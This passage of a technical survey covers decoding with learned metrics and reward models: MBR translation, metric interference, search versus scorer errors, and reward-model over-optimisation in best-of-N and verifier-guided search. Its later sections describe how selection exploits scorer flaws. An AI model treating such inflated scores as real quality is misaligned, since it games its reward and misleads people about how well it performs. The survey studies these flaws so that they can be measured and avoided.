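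chrF measures overlap in short runs of characters, and YiSi compares word meanings using a neural network not trained on human ratings. Only the two BLEURT versions gave significantly better translations than beam search. In the German–English test, beam search already had a low error score of 0.35, and the BLEURT versions reduced it to 0.30 and 0.27.

The outputs chosen using BLEURT were far less probable than the beam search output, and their BLEU scores were 5 to 9 points lower. A drop in BLEU is therefore weak evidence of a worse translation when outputs are chosen using a learned metric.

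BLEURT scores became less reliable once BLEURT was used to select the output. BLEURT v0.2 ranked the human translation above beam search, as the translators did. But it scored the output selected with BLEURT at 79.0, above the human translation's 75.6, even though the translators' error score for the selected output was about four times as high. Selecting with BLEURT did improve the translations, but by less than the BLEURT scores suggested. Selecting with YiSi raised the YiSi score from 85.3 to 86.0, while the error score rose from 2.03 to 2.45.

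### Errors the metric overlooks

In the train example, the result depends on how much the metric penalises a wrong number. Suppose the penalty is very small and the score depends mainly on wording. C shares its word order with A and its verb with B, so the metric might give 0.88 for A against C, 0.86 for B against C and 0.80 for A against B. The averages become 0.89 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.91 for C. The decoder now returns C, which has the wrong departure time, although the other two samples have the right one.

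Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found this failure in COMET. They translated between German and English with 100 samples per sentence. In one case, the source said that a musician had left his band in 1970, and the translation chosen with COMET said 1980. They checked the apparent number errors by hand and counted the genuine ones as a share of all numbers in the source or the translation:

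| Metric used for selection | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

Results for people's names were similar. On English–German, beam search scored 70.0 for matching the names in the reference, MBR with chrF++ scored 62.4, and MBR with the two COMET versions scored 54.2 and 53.3. A second human translation scored only 77.7 because the automatic name matching was imperfect.

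An earlier test had not revealed this weakness, because COMET usually scored a correct human translation higher than the same translation with its numbers swapped. But candidates in a pool of samples differ in many ways, and better wording elsewhere can outweigh a small penalty for a wrong number. Beam search output contained fewer such errors than any of the MBR outputs, so the weakness matters less when researchers use COMET only to grade beam search output.

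Part of the problem comes from using samples as references. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead selected the sample closest to two human translations, the gap between COMET and the other metrics narrowed, but COMET still did worse. Retraining the 2020 version of COMET on synthetic errors also helped only partly, raising the English–German score for names from 54.2 to 60.5, still well below the score for beam search.

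### Why the selecting metric cannot grade the output

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term *metric interference* for cases where researchers evaluate a system with the same metric they used to build or steer it, or with a closely related one. They generated 20 candidates per sentence with Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised for translation, and selected among them by MBR decoding with each of four metrics. They then graded all outputs with nine metrics. These are some of the English–Chinese results, where a lower MetricX score is better:

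| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point but slightly lowered the BLEURT score, and selecting with BLEURT did the reverse. In the other three translation directions, selecting with either metric raised both scores. The pattern was similar with a 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

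To separate real improvement from interference, Pombal and colleagues compared two changes to the greedy 7-billion-parameter system. The first replaced it with the larger model, which involved no metric. COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had improved or worsened for more than 70% of sentences. The second used COMET to select translations. Agreement fell to about 63%, and COMET gave the more favourable result in most of the disagreements. Translations with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Without interference, a COMET difference that large would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

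A comparison of COMET with human ratings showed the same distortion. At a 2024 translation competition, a Tower system that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. The organisers' automatic ranking used MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, so scoring with metrics other than the one used for decoding did not remove the problem.

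Selecting the highest-scoring translation favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance as well as candidates that are good. Suppose 20 translations are equally good, and the scorer adds a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point to each. The top score will be, on average, 1.87 points above the mean, or 2.25 points with 50 translations, even though quality has not changed. A second scorer with independent errors would show no gain on average, but one whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first scorer's would still show a false gain of 0.93 points with 20 translations.

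**A metric used to select outputs cannot also be used to evaluate them.** A higher score on that metric shows that the search worked, but not how much quality improved, or whether it improved at all. The same applies to a reward model. Mudgal and colleagues, for example, matched the reward of best-of-N with fewer candidates. This was evidence of a more efficient search, but a claim about better responses would need another measure.

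A metric can differ greatly from the one used to select the output and still be inaccurate. On the competition data, Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric reproduced human comparisons between the Tower system and its competitors, with 1 as perfect agreement. COMET, which was used to select the output, scored 0.828, while MetricX scored 0.822 and chrF 0.596. Their own correction, which uses several other metrics to predict what COMET's score would have been without interference, also scored 0.828 in its main version and up to 0.866 with a different choice of metrics and training data. Human ratings, or correct answers where a task has them, are safer evidence than any of these.

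### What happens as the pool grows

In MBR decoding, a larger pool usually means both more candidates and more pseudo-references. More candidates make the search more likely to find a translation that the metric overrates, while more pseudo-references make each candidate's average score less dependent on a few samples.

Pombal and colleagues repeated the English–Chinese experiment with 50 candidates instead of 20. Scores on all nine metrics improved, both for MBR with COMET and for MBR with BLEURT. With COMET as the selecting metric, COMET rose from 88.38 to 88.72 and chrF from 39.75 to 40.35. These scores give no sign that the larger pool did harm, though some of the metrics share COMET's biases.

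Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, kept the number of candidates at 256 and increased only the number of pseudo-references. Their base model was M2M100, with 418 million parameters, and the table shows the English–German results with COMET as the selecting metric:

| Output | COMET | CometKiwi | BLEURT | BLEU |
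|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without MBR | 75.1 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 23.2 |
| MBR, 4 pseudo-references | 82.3 | 78.4 | 56.5 | 21.9 |
| MBR, 32 pseudo-references | 83.1 | 78.8 | 57.1 | 22.4 |
| MBR, 256 pseudo-references | 83.1 | 78.9 | 57.1 | 22.7 |

Adding pseudo-references improved the other metrics, but COMET rose much more, and BLEU stayed below its starting point. Soetedjo and colleagues argue that a larger search space worsens overfitting to the metric, but this experiment cannot test that because the number of candidates never changed.

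As a remedy, they also propose removing the smaller, less regular patterns from the table of pairwise scores before averaging. With BLEURT as the selecting metric, the strongest version lowered BLEURT by 1.0 point and raised BLEU by 0.6 and COMET by 0.1. They collected no human ratings, so it is unknown whether readers would notice an improvement.

The clearest sign of harm from more candidates comes from quality-estimation reranking. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, developed a method to save computation by stopping once the best score had stabilised, with a maximum of 512 candidates. One of their base models was Hy-MT2, a translation model with 30 billion parameters. On test data from the 2024 competition, with CometKiwi as the selecting metric, it gave these results:

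| Candidates per sentence | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF++ | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 57 | 0.829 | 0.881 | 48.77 | −2.03 |
| About 129 | 0.832 | 0.882 | 48.54 | −2.06 |
| About 273 | 0.834 | 0.882 | 48.19 | −2.16 |
| 512 | 0.837 | 0.880 | 47.67 | −2.37 |

The results for the first three pool sizes are averages over all the models and test sets. xCOMET is a relative of COMET, and GEMBA uses a large language model to find translation errors, with scores closer to zero being better. As the pool grew, scores on the metric used for selection kept rising while GEMBA and chrF++ scores fell. The fall in GEMBA is more worrying because chrF++, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation, and BLEU fell in tests by Freitag and colleagues even when human ratings improved.

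This is only suggestive evidence of over-optimisation. The stopping rule gave different sentences different pool sizes, there were no human ratings, and other models gave mixed results. For Qwen3, a general-purpose model that translated less well, GEMBA and xCOMET scores were both better with the full pool than with the smallest one. A weaker model may need more attempts before it produces a good translation.

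MBR decoding with COMET showed no comparable decline for Hy-MT2, and GEMBA scores barely changed. A likely reason is that in quality-estimation reranking, a candidate can be selected because of one inflated score, while in MBR decoding it must score well when compared with most of the other samples. These comparisons do not help when the metric makes the same mistake in all of them, as COMET did with numbers.

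### How much protection a small pool gives

In all of these experiments, the base model wrote every candidate in full before the metric scored it, so the system could only select translations that the base model was reasonably likely to produce. If a certain kind of bad output has a total probability of one in a million, a pool of 20 samples contains one about once in 50,000 sentences, and a pool of 512 about once in 2,000. Even if the metric gave such outputs its highest score, the system would almost never select them. Training on the metric, unlike selecting from a pool, can make improbable outputs common. Pombal and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a translation model to maximise BLEURT, and the model learned to produce absurd translations with high scores.

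Small pools protect much less against mistakes that the base model makes often than against rare ones. If 5% of samples contain a wrong number, a pool of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one such sample, and a pool of 100 has a 99% chance. The metric then almost entirely determines whether the decoder returns a sample with the mistake.

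## Separating search error from scorer error when a reward guides generation

Two categories, search error and scorer error, are enough for classical translation because its beam search considers every token in the vocabulary and ranks prefixes by an exact running total of the final score. A reward-guided decoder usually considers only a few continuations sampled from the base model, and it may rank prefixes with one score and complete responses with another. If it returns a poor response, a search error could therefore have several causes, each with a different remedy.

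### Four ways to lose a good response

- *Proposal failure*: the base model never writes the good response, or its opening, among the candidates that the search considers.
- *Prefix-scoring error*: the base model proposes a good prefix, but the search drops it because its score understates how good its completions will be.
- *Capacity failure*: the prefix has an accurate score, but the search keeps too few prefixes for it to survive.
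- *Scorer error*: the search completes the good response, but the final scorer ranks a worse one above it.

Proposal failures, prefix-scoring errors and capacity failures all cause search errors when the final scorer ranks the lost response above the one returned. If it doesn't, better search would not have helped.

Capacity failures are easy to overlook because they can occur even when prefix scores are accurate. A value function gives the average final score of a prefix's completions, but the search is meant to find the single best one. A prefix with very mixed completions can have a mediocre average and still lead to the best response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives examples in which beam search does badly even though the value function has no estimation error. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) describes a beam of width 2 that keeps a step that made its solution less likely to succeed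 and drops a more useful prefix, which an unlimited beam would have kept.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, separate proposal from selection mathematically. They call a prefix *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. Suppose the search keeps one prefix per step, and each of $N$ sampled continuations is viable with probability $p$. The chance of losing every viable prefix at that step is then at least

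$$(1-p)^N + S$$

where $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that the base model proposes no viable continuation, and $S$ is a lower bound on the chance that it proposes one but a dead end scores higher. With $p = 0.1$, the proposal term falls from 43% at $N = 8$ to 3% at $N = 32$. But the expected number of dead ends rises from about 7 to about 29, and any of them may get too high a score by chance.

A wider beam helps because one overrated dead end cannot push out every viable prefix. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* also points out that a beam of width $k$ loses a correct path only if at least $k$ wrong ones outscore it. Suppose each of 29 dead ends has a 5% chance of outscoring all the viable prefixes. If their errors are independent, a beam of width 1 loses every viable prefix 77% of the time, but a beam of width 4 does so only about 5% of the time. Similar prefixes tend to share errors, so a real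 beam offers less protection.

### Finding where the good response went

The four kinds of failure suggest a diagnostic procedure:

1. Sample many complete responses from the base model, far more than the search considers, and have people or an answer key judge them. If none is good, the base model is the limit, at least for a sample of that size.
2. Score the same responses with the final scorer. If a bad response ranks above a good one, there is a scorer error.
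3. Compare the best final score in the sample with that of the response the search returned. A higher score in the sample proves a search error.
4. Trace each lost response through the search. If the search never considered its opening, this is a proposal failure. If the search dropped a prefix, complete that prefix many times and average the final scores. If ranking by these averages would have saved the prefix, its loss was a prefix-scoring error. If not, it was a capacity failure.

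The table shows an invented case. The search scores five openings, A to E, and keeps the two with the highest prefix scores. It completes each once and returns the response with the higher final score. A wide sample from the base model also contains F. Judges rate true quality from 0 to 10.

| Response | Prefix score | Average final score of the prefix's completions | Final score | True quality |
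|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 5 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 7 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 3 |
| F | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 9 |

The search keeps A and B and returns B, which has a quality of 5. The base model can do better, since the wide sample contains F, D and C. There is a scorer error because E has the highest final score but the lowest quality, and there is also a search error because four responses outscore B.

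The search lost these responses for different reasons. F is a proposal failure because the search never sampled its opening. If that opening has a probability of 1%, five samples include it about 5% of the time, while 500 samples almost always do. D is a prefix-scoring error because its opening scored only 0.30, although its completions average 0.75, the highest of all. C is a capacity failure. Its prefix score was accurate, and ranking the openings by the average score of their completions would still have put it third, behind D and B.

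Changing one part of the system at a time gives these results:

| Change | Openings kept | Response returned | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | B | 5 |
| Keep three openings | A, B, C | C | 7 |
| Keep four openings | A, B, C, E | E | 3 |
| Rank openings by the averages | B, D | D | 8 |
| Use a perfect final scorer | A, B | B | 5 |
| Add F's opening to the candidates | A, F | F | 9 |

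Keeping a third opening improves the result, but keeping a fourth ruins it, because the search then reaches E, which the scorer rates too highly. The narrower search had missed E, so this scorer error had no effect. Exact search revealed the problem of empty translations in the same way. Making only the final scorer perfect doesn't change the result, because the search has already dropped every response better than B. So if fixing one part doesn't improve the result, that is weak evidence that the part was working correctly before.

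Best-of-N is the easiest case to diagnose because it scores only complete responses. If the pool contains a correct response and the decoder returns a wrong one, the error comes from the final scorer. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. On average, at least one solution was correct for 79.8% of problems, but the solution ranked highest by a process reward model (PRM) was correct for only 72.7%. The 7.1-point gap is scorer error. The remaining 20.2% are proposal failures, where none of the eight samples was correct. Cinquin et al. treat the gap as evidence that the PRM also misjudges unfinished solutions, but best-of-N alone can't show that.

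In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a large gap of the same kind with four base models and four reward models, using ten samples per problem. For the smallest base model, all four reward models did worse than majority voting.

The same method can fail for different reasons on different tasks. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had language models write several programs for each task, along with tests to choose among them. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the main problem was that the tests did not separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, the models also often failed to write any correct program, even after many attempts.

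### Why exact search does not carry over

The third step of the diagnosis compares the search with a sample, because the true maximum is usually impossible to compute. In translation, Stahlberg and Byrne could compute it because log-probability never rises as text grows, which let them discard low-scoring prefixes safely. A reward can rise as text grows, so discarding a low-scoring prefix could lose the best response. For example, the best complete response so far might have a reward of 2, while a prefix that has only restated the question has a reward of −1. The prefix's next sentence may contain the answer and bring the reward to 3.

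Stahlberg and Byrne ran into a mild form of this problem when they divided scores by output length, because a longer output can then score higher than its own prefix. They restored exact search by keeping a separate bound for each length, which worked because the score at a fixed length again depends only on log-probability. No simple count captures how a learned reward depends on content, so the problem can't be divided up in a similar way.

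When a decoder adds the reward to log-probability, knowing the maximum possible reward would let it safely discard any prefix that would score below the best response found so far even if its completion earned that maximum. But reward models trained on comparisons have no built-in maximum, and an upper bound set too high would prune very little. With the weight of 1.5 used in *ARGS* and a bound 10 points above the reward of the best response found, the decoder would keep a prefix even if it were three million times less probable than that response.

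Some verifier scores never rise as steps are added. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. No factor exceeds 1, so the pruning rule is valid again. The rule still helps little in practice, because correct steps should score close to 1. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 scores 0.82, and the search would have to explore every prefix scoring above that, including countless rewordings of the same correct steps. Cinquin and colleagues note that nobody can list all the possible next steps, so they sampled steps until another draw no longer seemed worth the computation. This does not guarantee finding the best step.

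Exhaustive search is possible for very short responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever" in one word. They tested ten reward models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. This took about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma. With two-token replies, even the smaller vocabulary gives 16 billion combinations. For longer replies, they used an optimisation method that can find high-scoring text but can't prove that nothing scores higher.

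For ordinary responses, then, researchers can find individual search errors but can't count them all, as Stahlberg and Byrne did for translation.

### Verifier-guided search on mathematics problems

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to locate these failures. The experiments used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems in five levels of difficulty from MATH. The base models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each trained further on solutions to the training problems.

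Two kinds of verifier guided the search. The first, an *outcome value model*, predicted the chance that a partial solution would reach the correct answer. It was trained on complete solutions sampled from the base model, with every step labeled by whether the final answer was correct. The second was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with a correctness label for each step.

The search sampled eight next steps for each of its $b$ partial solutions and kept the best $b$ of the $8b$ candidates. Yu and colleagues compared the search's $b$ finished solutions with $b$ solutions sampled independently without a verifier. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution was correct.

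At first the search was far ahead, but its advantage disappeared as $b$ grew. Their follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), gives exact figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K with an outcome value model:

| Solutions returned | Repeated sampling | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% |

The reversal appeared with both base models, both datasets and both verifiers. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32 solutions. The reversal was generally larger on harder problems. The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. The last column shows results when the training data contained no level 5 problems.

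| Verifier | Solutions returned | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, none in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that search with the outcome value model failed to solve when it kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. They defined a *generation failure* as a step where no candidate was valid, and a *selection failure* as a case where valid candidates existed but the search kept none.

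Selection accounted for 77.1% to 88.6% of the failures across the datasets and base models. Failures were most common where few candidates were valid. In a separate test of the first step alone, increasing the number of candidates to 256 produced a valid one for more problems, but the verifiers kept a valid one only slightly more often, or even less often. The attribution was not run for search with a PRM, but similar results were expected.

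### What a selection failure can mean

The share of selection failures is high partly because of how a valid candidate is defined. With 64 candidates and 16 completions of each, a step counts as having a valid candidate if any of 1,024 completions succeeds. If each completion had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, this would still happen 64% of the time. Dropping the valid candidate would then count as a selection failure by the verifier, even though that candidate would almost certainly have failed anyway. The figures show that the base model could sometimes have recovered, but not that a perfect value function would have solved 77% to 89% of the missed problems.

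The label "selection failure" also combines several of the four errors. Suppose the search drops a path to a correct solution and returns a wrong one. If the verifier would have scored the complete correct solution higher than the wrong one, this is a search error. If it would have scored the wrong one higher, this is a scorer error, and a wider search with the same verifier would still have chosen the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues count both as selection failures because they compare the search with the answer key rather than with the verifier's ranking of complete solutions.

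One of their experiments partly separates the two. They completed each candidate once, scored the completed solution with the same verifier, and used that score to choose which candidates to keep. The share of steps at which a valid candidate survived rose by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, and by 2.5 to 6.0 points when the test problems came from a difficulty level missing from training. So some of the loss came from scoring unfinished text. The gains probably understate how much, because a single random completion is a noisy estimate of whether a prefix leads to a correct solution.

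Random selection helped more on MATH. Yu and colleagues drew candidates with probabilities that depended only weakly on score. At the weakest setting, if scores lie between 0 and 1, the top candidate is at most about 11% more likely to be drawn than the bottom one. This nearly random choice kept a valid candidate more often than taking the top eight, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on both unfamiliar levels, probably because the highest-ranked candidates resemble one another and fail together. The measure also favours a varied selection, since a single valid survivor counts as success.

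The follow-up provides stronger evidence that selection matters, because it changed the selection and measured the final result. Its value model also estimates how uncertain each score is, and the search samples candidates according to how likely each is to be the best. Coverage rose from 85.8% to 90.5% with 16 solutions, almost level with repeated sampling, but fell from 75.4% to 67.8% with a single solution, so the method lost some of the early advantage.

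Coverage credits repeated sampling with every correct solution in the pool, even if no available scorer could pick it out, so these results are limited evidence about a system that must give one answer. In the experiments of Cinquin and colleagues, the best beam search answered 71.9% of problems correctly and best-of-8 answered 72.7%, which is not a significant difference. The eight samples had 79.8% coverage, so comparing the beam search with coverage would have suggested a gap of almost 8 points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and point out that coverage is the right measure when something other than the scorer can identify a correct solution, as in automatic theorem proving.

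The search also generated more text than independent sampling in this comparison, because it samples eight next steps for every solution it keeps. One guided solution therefore takes roughly as much generated text as eight independent ones. In the Mistral experiment, the guided solution was correct on 75.4% of GSM8K problems, while at least one of eight independent solutions was correct on 84.7%. The search's early advantage is therefore less impressive where a reliable checker can pick out a correct solution. Without a checker, a scorer must choose among the eight, and the result depends on that scorer's errors. The search later fell behind despite generating far more text.

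## When more search against a reward model lowers quality

Adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected score, but it can lower the winner's quality. If true quality falls while the score keeps rising, the search has *over-optimised* the scorer. Not every imperfect scorer leads to this. Some scorers that misrank a quarter of all pairs do no harm at any pool size, while others that misrank one pair in 800 eventually ruin the output.

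### The condition for harm

Best-of-N is the simplest case because it makes one choice among independent samples. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's samples that a response outscores, so a response at $u = 0.99$ beats 99% of them. Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at that position. The winner of $N$ samples lies below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. The winner's expected quality is therefore

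$$Q(N) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Integrating by parts gives the effect of one more candidate:

$$Q(N+1) - Q(N) = \int_0^1 q'(u)\, u^N (1-u)\, du$$

Here $q'(u)$ is the rate at which quality changes with score rank. The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is never negative, so an extra candidate can lower expected quality only if $q$ falls somewhere. The weight peaks at $u = N/(N+1)$, which is 0.9 for 9 candidates and 0.999 for 999. An extra candidate therefore lowers expected quality only if quality falls at the high scores that a search of that size reaches. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies *tail calibration*, which concerns this same relation between score rank and true quality within a pool.

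Ordinary noise does not meet the condition. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every response. If quality is also Gaussian, with variance $\tau^2$, and both are measured from their averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, s$$

Expected quality rises with the score $s$, so more candidates always help. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the best of 20 candidates scores 2.64 points above average, but its quality is only 1.32 points above average. More candidates help even if quality isn't Gaussian, because with noise of this kind a higher score always means higher expected quality.

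A rare flaw that earns a very high score is more dangerous. Suppose 20% of a base model's answers are correct, and one answer in a thousand is wrong but has a flaw that gets it the top score. Suppose also that the scorer otherwise ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

| Candidates | Pools with a flawed answer | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 88% |
| 24 | 2% | 97% |
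| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

This scorer puts 99.9% of random correct–wrong pairs in the right order, but its top choice from 1,000 candidates is correct only 37% of the time. A scorer with equal Gaussian noise that orders 75% of pairs correctly would keep making better choices as the pool grew. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is therefore a poor guide to how large a pool is safe.

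### The overestimation argument

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from Gaussian noise of equal variance. It assumes that a pool of $n$ candidates contains one correct candidate and $n-1$ wrong ones. The correct candidate has a quality advantage of $\Delta$, and every score has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of the wrong candidates benefits from having the luckiest of $n-1$ draws, which raises its expected score by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. The paper calls this *overestimation bias*. The single correct candidate gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to $\Delta$ gives a limit on the useful pool size:

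$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is 2.6 candidates if the advantage equals one standard deviation of the noise, 8.4 at two standard deviations, 91 at three, and almost 3,000 at four. So a modest improvement in the scorer would allow a much wider search.

The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At beam width $k$, each of the $k$ partial solutions received $k$ continuations, so the search chose among $k^2$ candidates. One scorer was the base model's own average log-probability per token, and the other was a PRM. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

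| Base model | Likelihood, width 1 | Likelihood, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The standard errors at width 4 ranged from 1.3 to 3.7 points, so some individual changes are uncertain. Still, the same search had no effect or did harm with one scorer and helped all three models with the other. This is good evidence that the scorer matters more than the width.

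It is weaker evidence for the formula, because nobody measured $\Delta$ or $\sigma$. The paper infers the limits from the results and says that the formula cannot give an exact width in practice. The translation experiments also showed that likelihood has systematic faults, so the decline may not be due to random noise. With the PRM, all three models did best at width 4, the largest width tested, so the experiment did not find the width at which wider search starts to lower quality.

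The larger problem is the assumption that only one candidate is correct. If 20% of samples are correct, a pool of 100 contains about 20 correct answers, and noise also raises the score of the highest-scoring one. The next table shows how often the top-scoring candidate is correct when the advantage equals one standard deviation of the noise. The last column keeps the 20% share but makes the scores of wrong answers 1.5 times as spread out.

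| Candidates | Exactly one correct | 20% correct on average | 20% correct, wrong scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 34% | 50% | 31% |
| 100 | 8% | 74% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 86% | 6% |

Accuracy falls in the first case because of the assumption that a pool of one contains only the correct answer and every added candidate is wrong. Even so, at 100 candidates the scorer finds the correct one 8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice. When the share of correct answers stays fixed, accuracy keeps rising far past the supposed limit of 2.6 candidates.

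The paper does acknowledge that several correct candidates would make selection easier, and calls its limit a lower bound on the safe width. What it proves is that, under its assumptions, the chance of a wrong candidate outscoring the correct one is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{\Delta_{\text{eff}}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{eff}}$ is the advantage minus the overestimation bias. At the limit this bound equals 1 and so says nothing. It does not prove that accuracy falls beyond the limit. Nor does it prove the paper's claim that search is guaranteed to help below it, because that depends on how often a single sample is correct. The assumption is most realistic for very hard problems, where correct answers are scarce, but even there each new sample has some chance of being correct.

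### When wrong answers have more extreme scores

The last column of the table does show over-optimisation, because the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct and wrong answers have Gaussian scores with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If the standard deviations are equal and $\mu_c > \mu_w$, accuracy approaches 100% as the pool grows, but if $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, it eventually approaches zero, however much higher correct answers score on average.

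In a pool of $n$, the top scores of the two groups are roughly $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}$ and $\mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$. They meet at a pool size $n^\star$ given by

$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With the numbers in the table, the crossover is at about 7 candidates. Halving the difference in spread moves it to almost 3,000, which is more candidates than most applications use. A scorer with this fault can therefore be harmless in practice.

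The theory also explains why pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to whether more search will help. Going from one candidate to two helps if the scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one more than half the time. The effect of going from 100 to 1,000 depends on the highest scores among correct answers and among wrong ones. As candidates are added, the accuracy of the selected answers can therefore rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

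Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of problem and base model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 responses for each pair. They scored the responses with six reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the condition under which more search eventually lowers accuracy seems to be common. Accuracy rose steadily in some settings and levelled off or fell in others.

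They also proposed a rule for stopping sampling early. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two Gaussian curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops sampling if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated crossover. With the reward model that most often showed a decline, the rule improved accuracy on the datasets where the decline occurred and saved computation. It did not raise accuracy where more samples were still helping. The rule doesn't check which answers are correct, so it can fail on hard problems where wrong answers score higher on average.

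### The best-of-N record and soft selection

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its preferences, and best-of-N then selected responses by proxy score. As $N$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell, approximately following

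$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

$d$ measures how far selection moves the output from what the base model usually writes. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, $\beta$ sets the eventual loss, and the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the experimenters could predict the peak for other sizes. With best-of-N, $d$ grows slowly, from 1.2 for 10 candidates to 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000.

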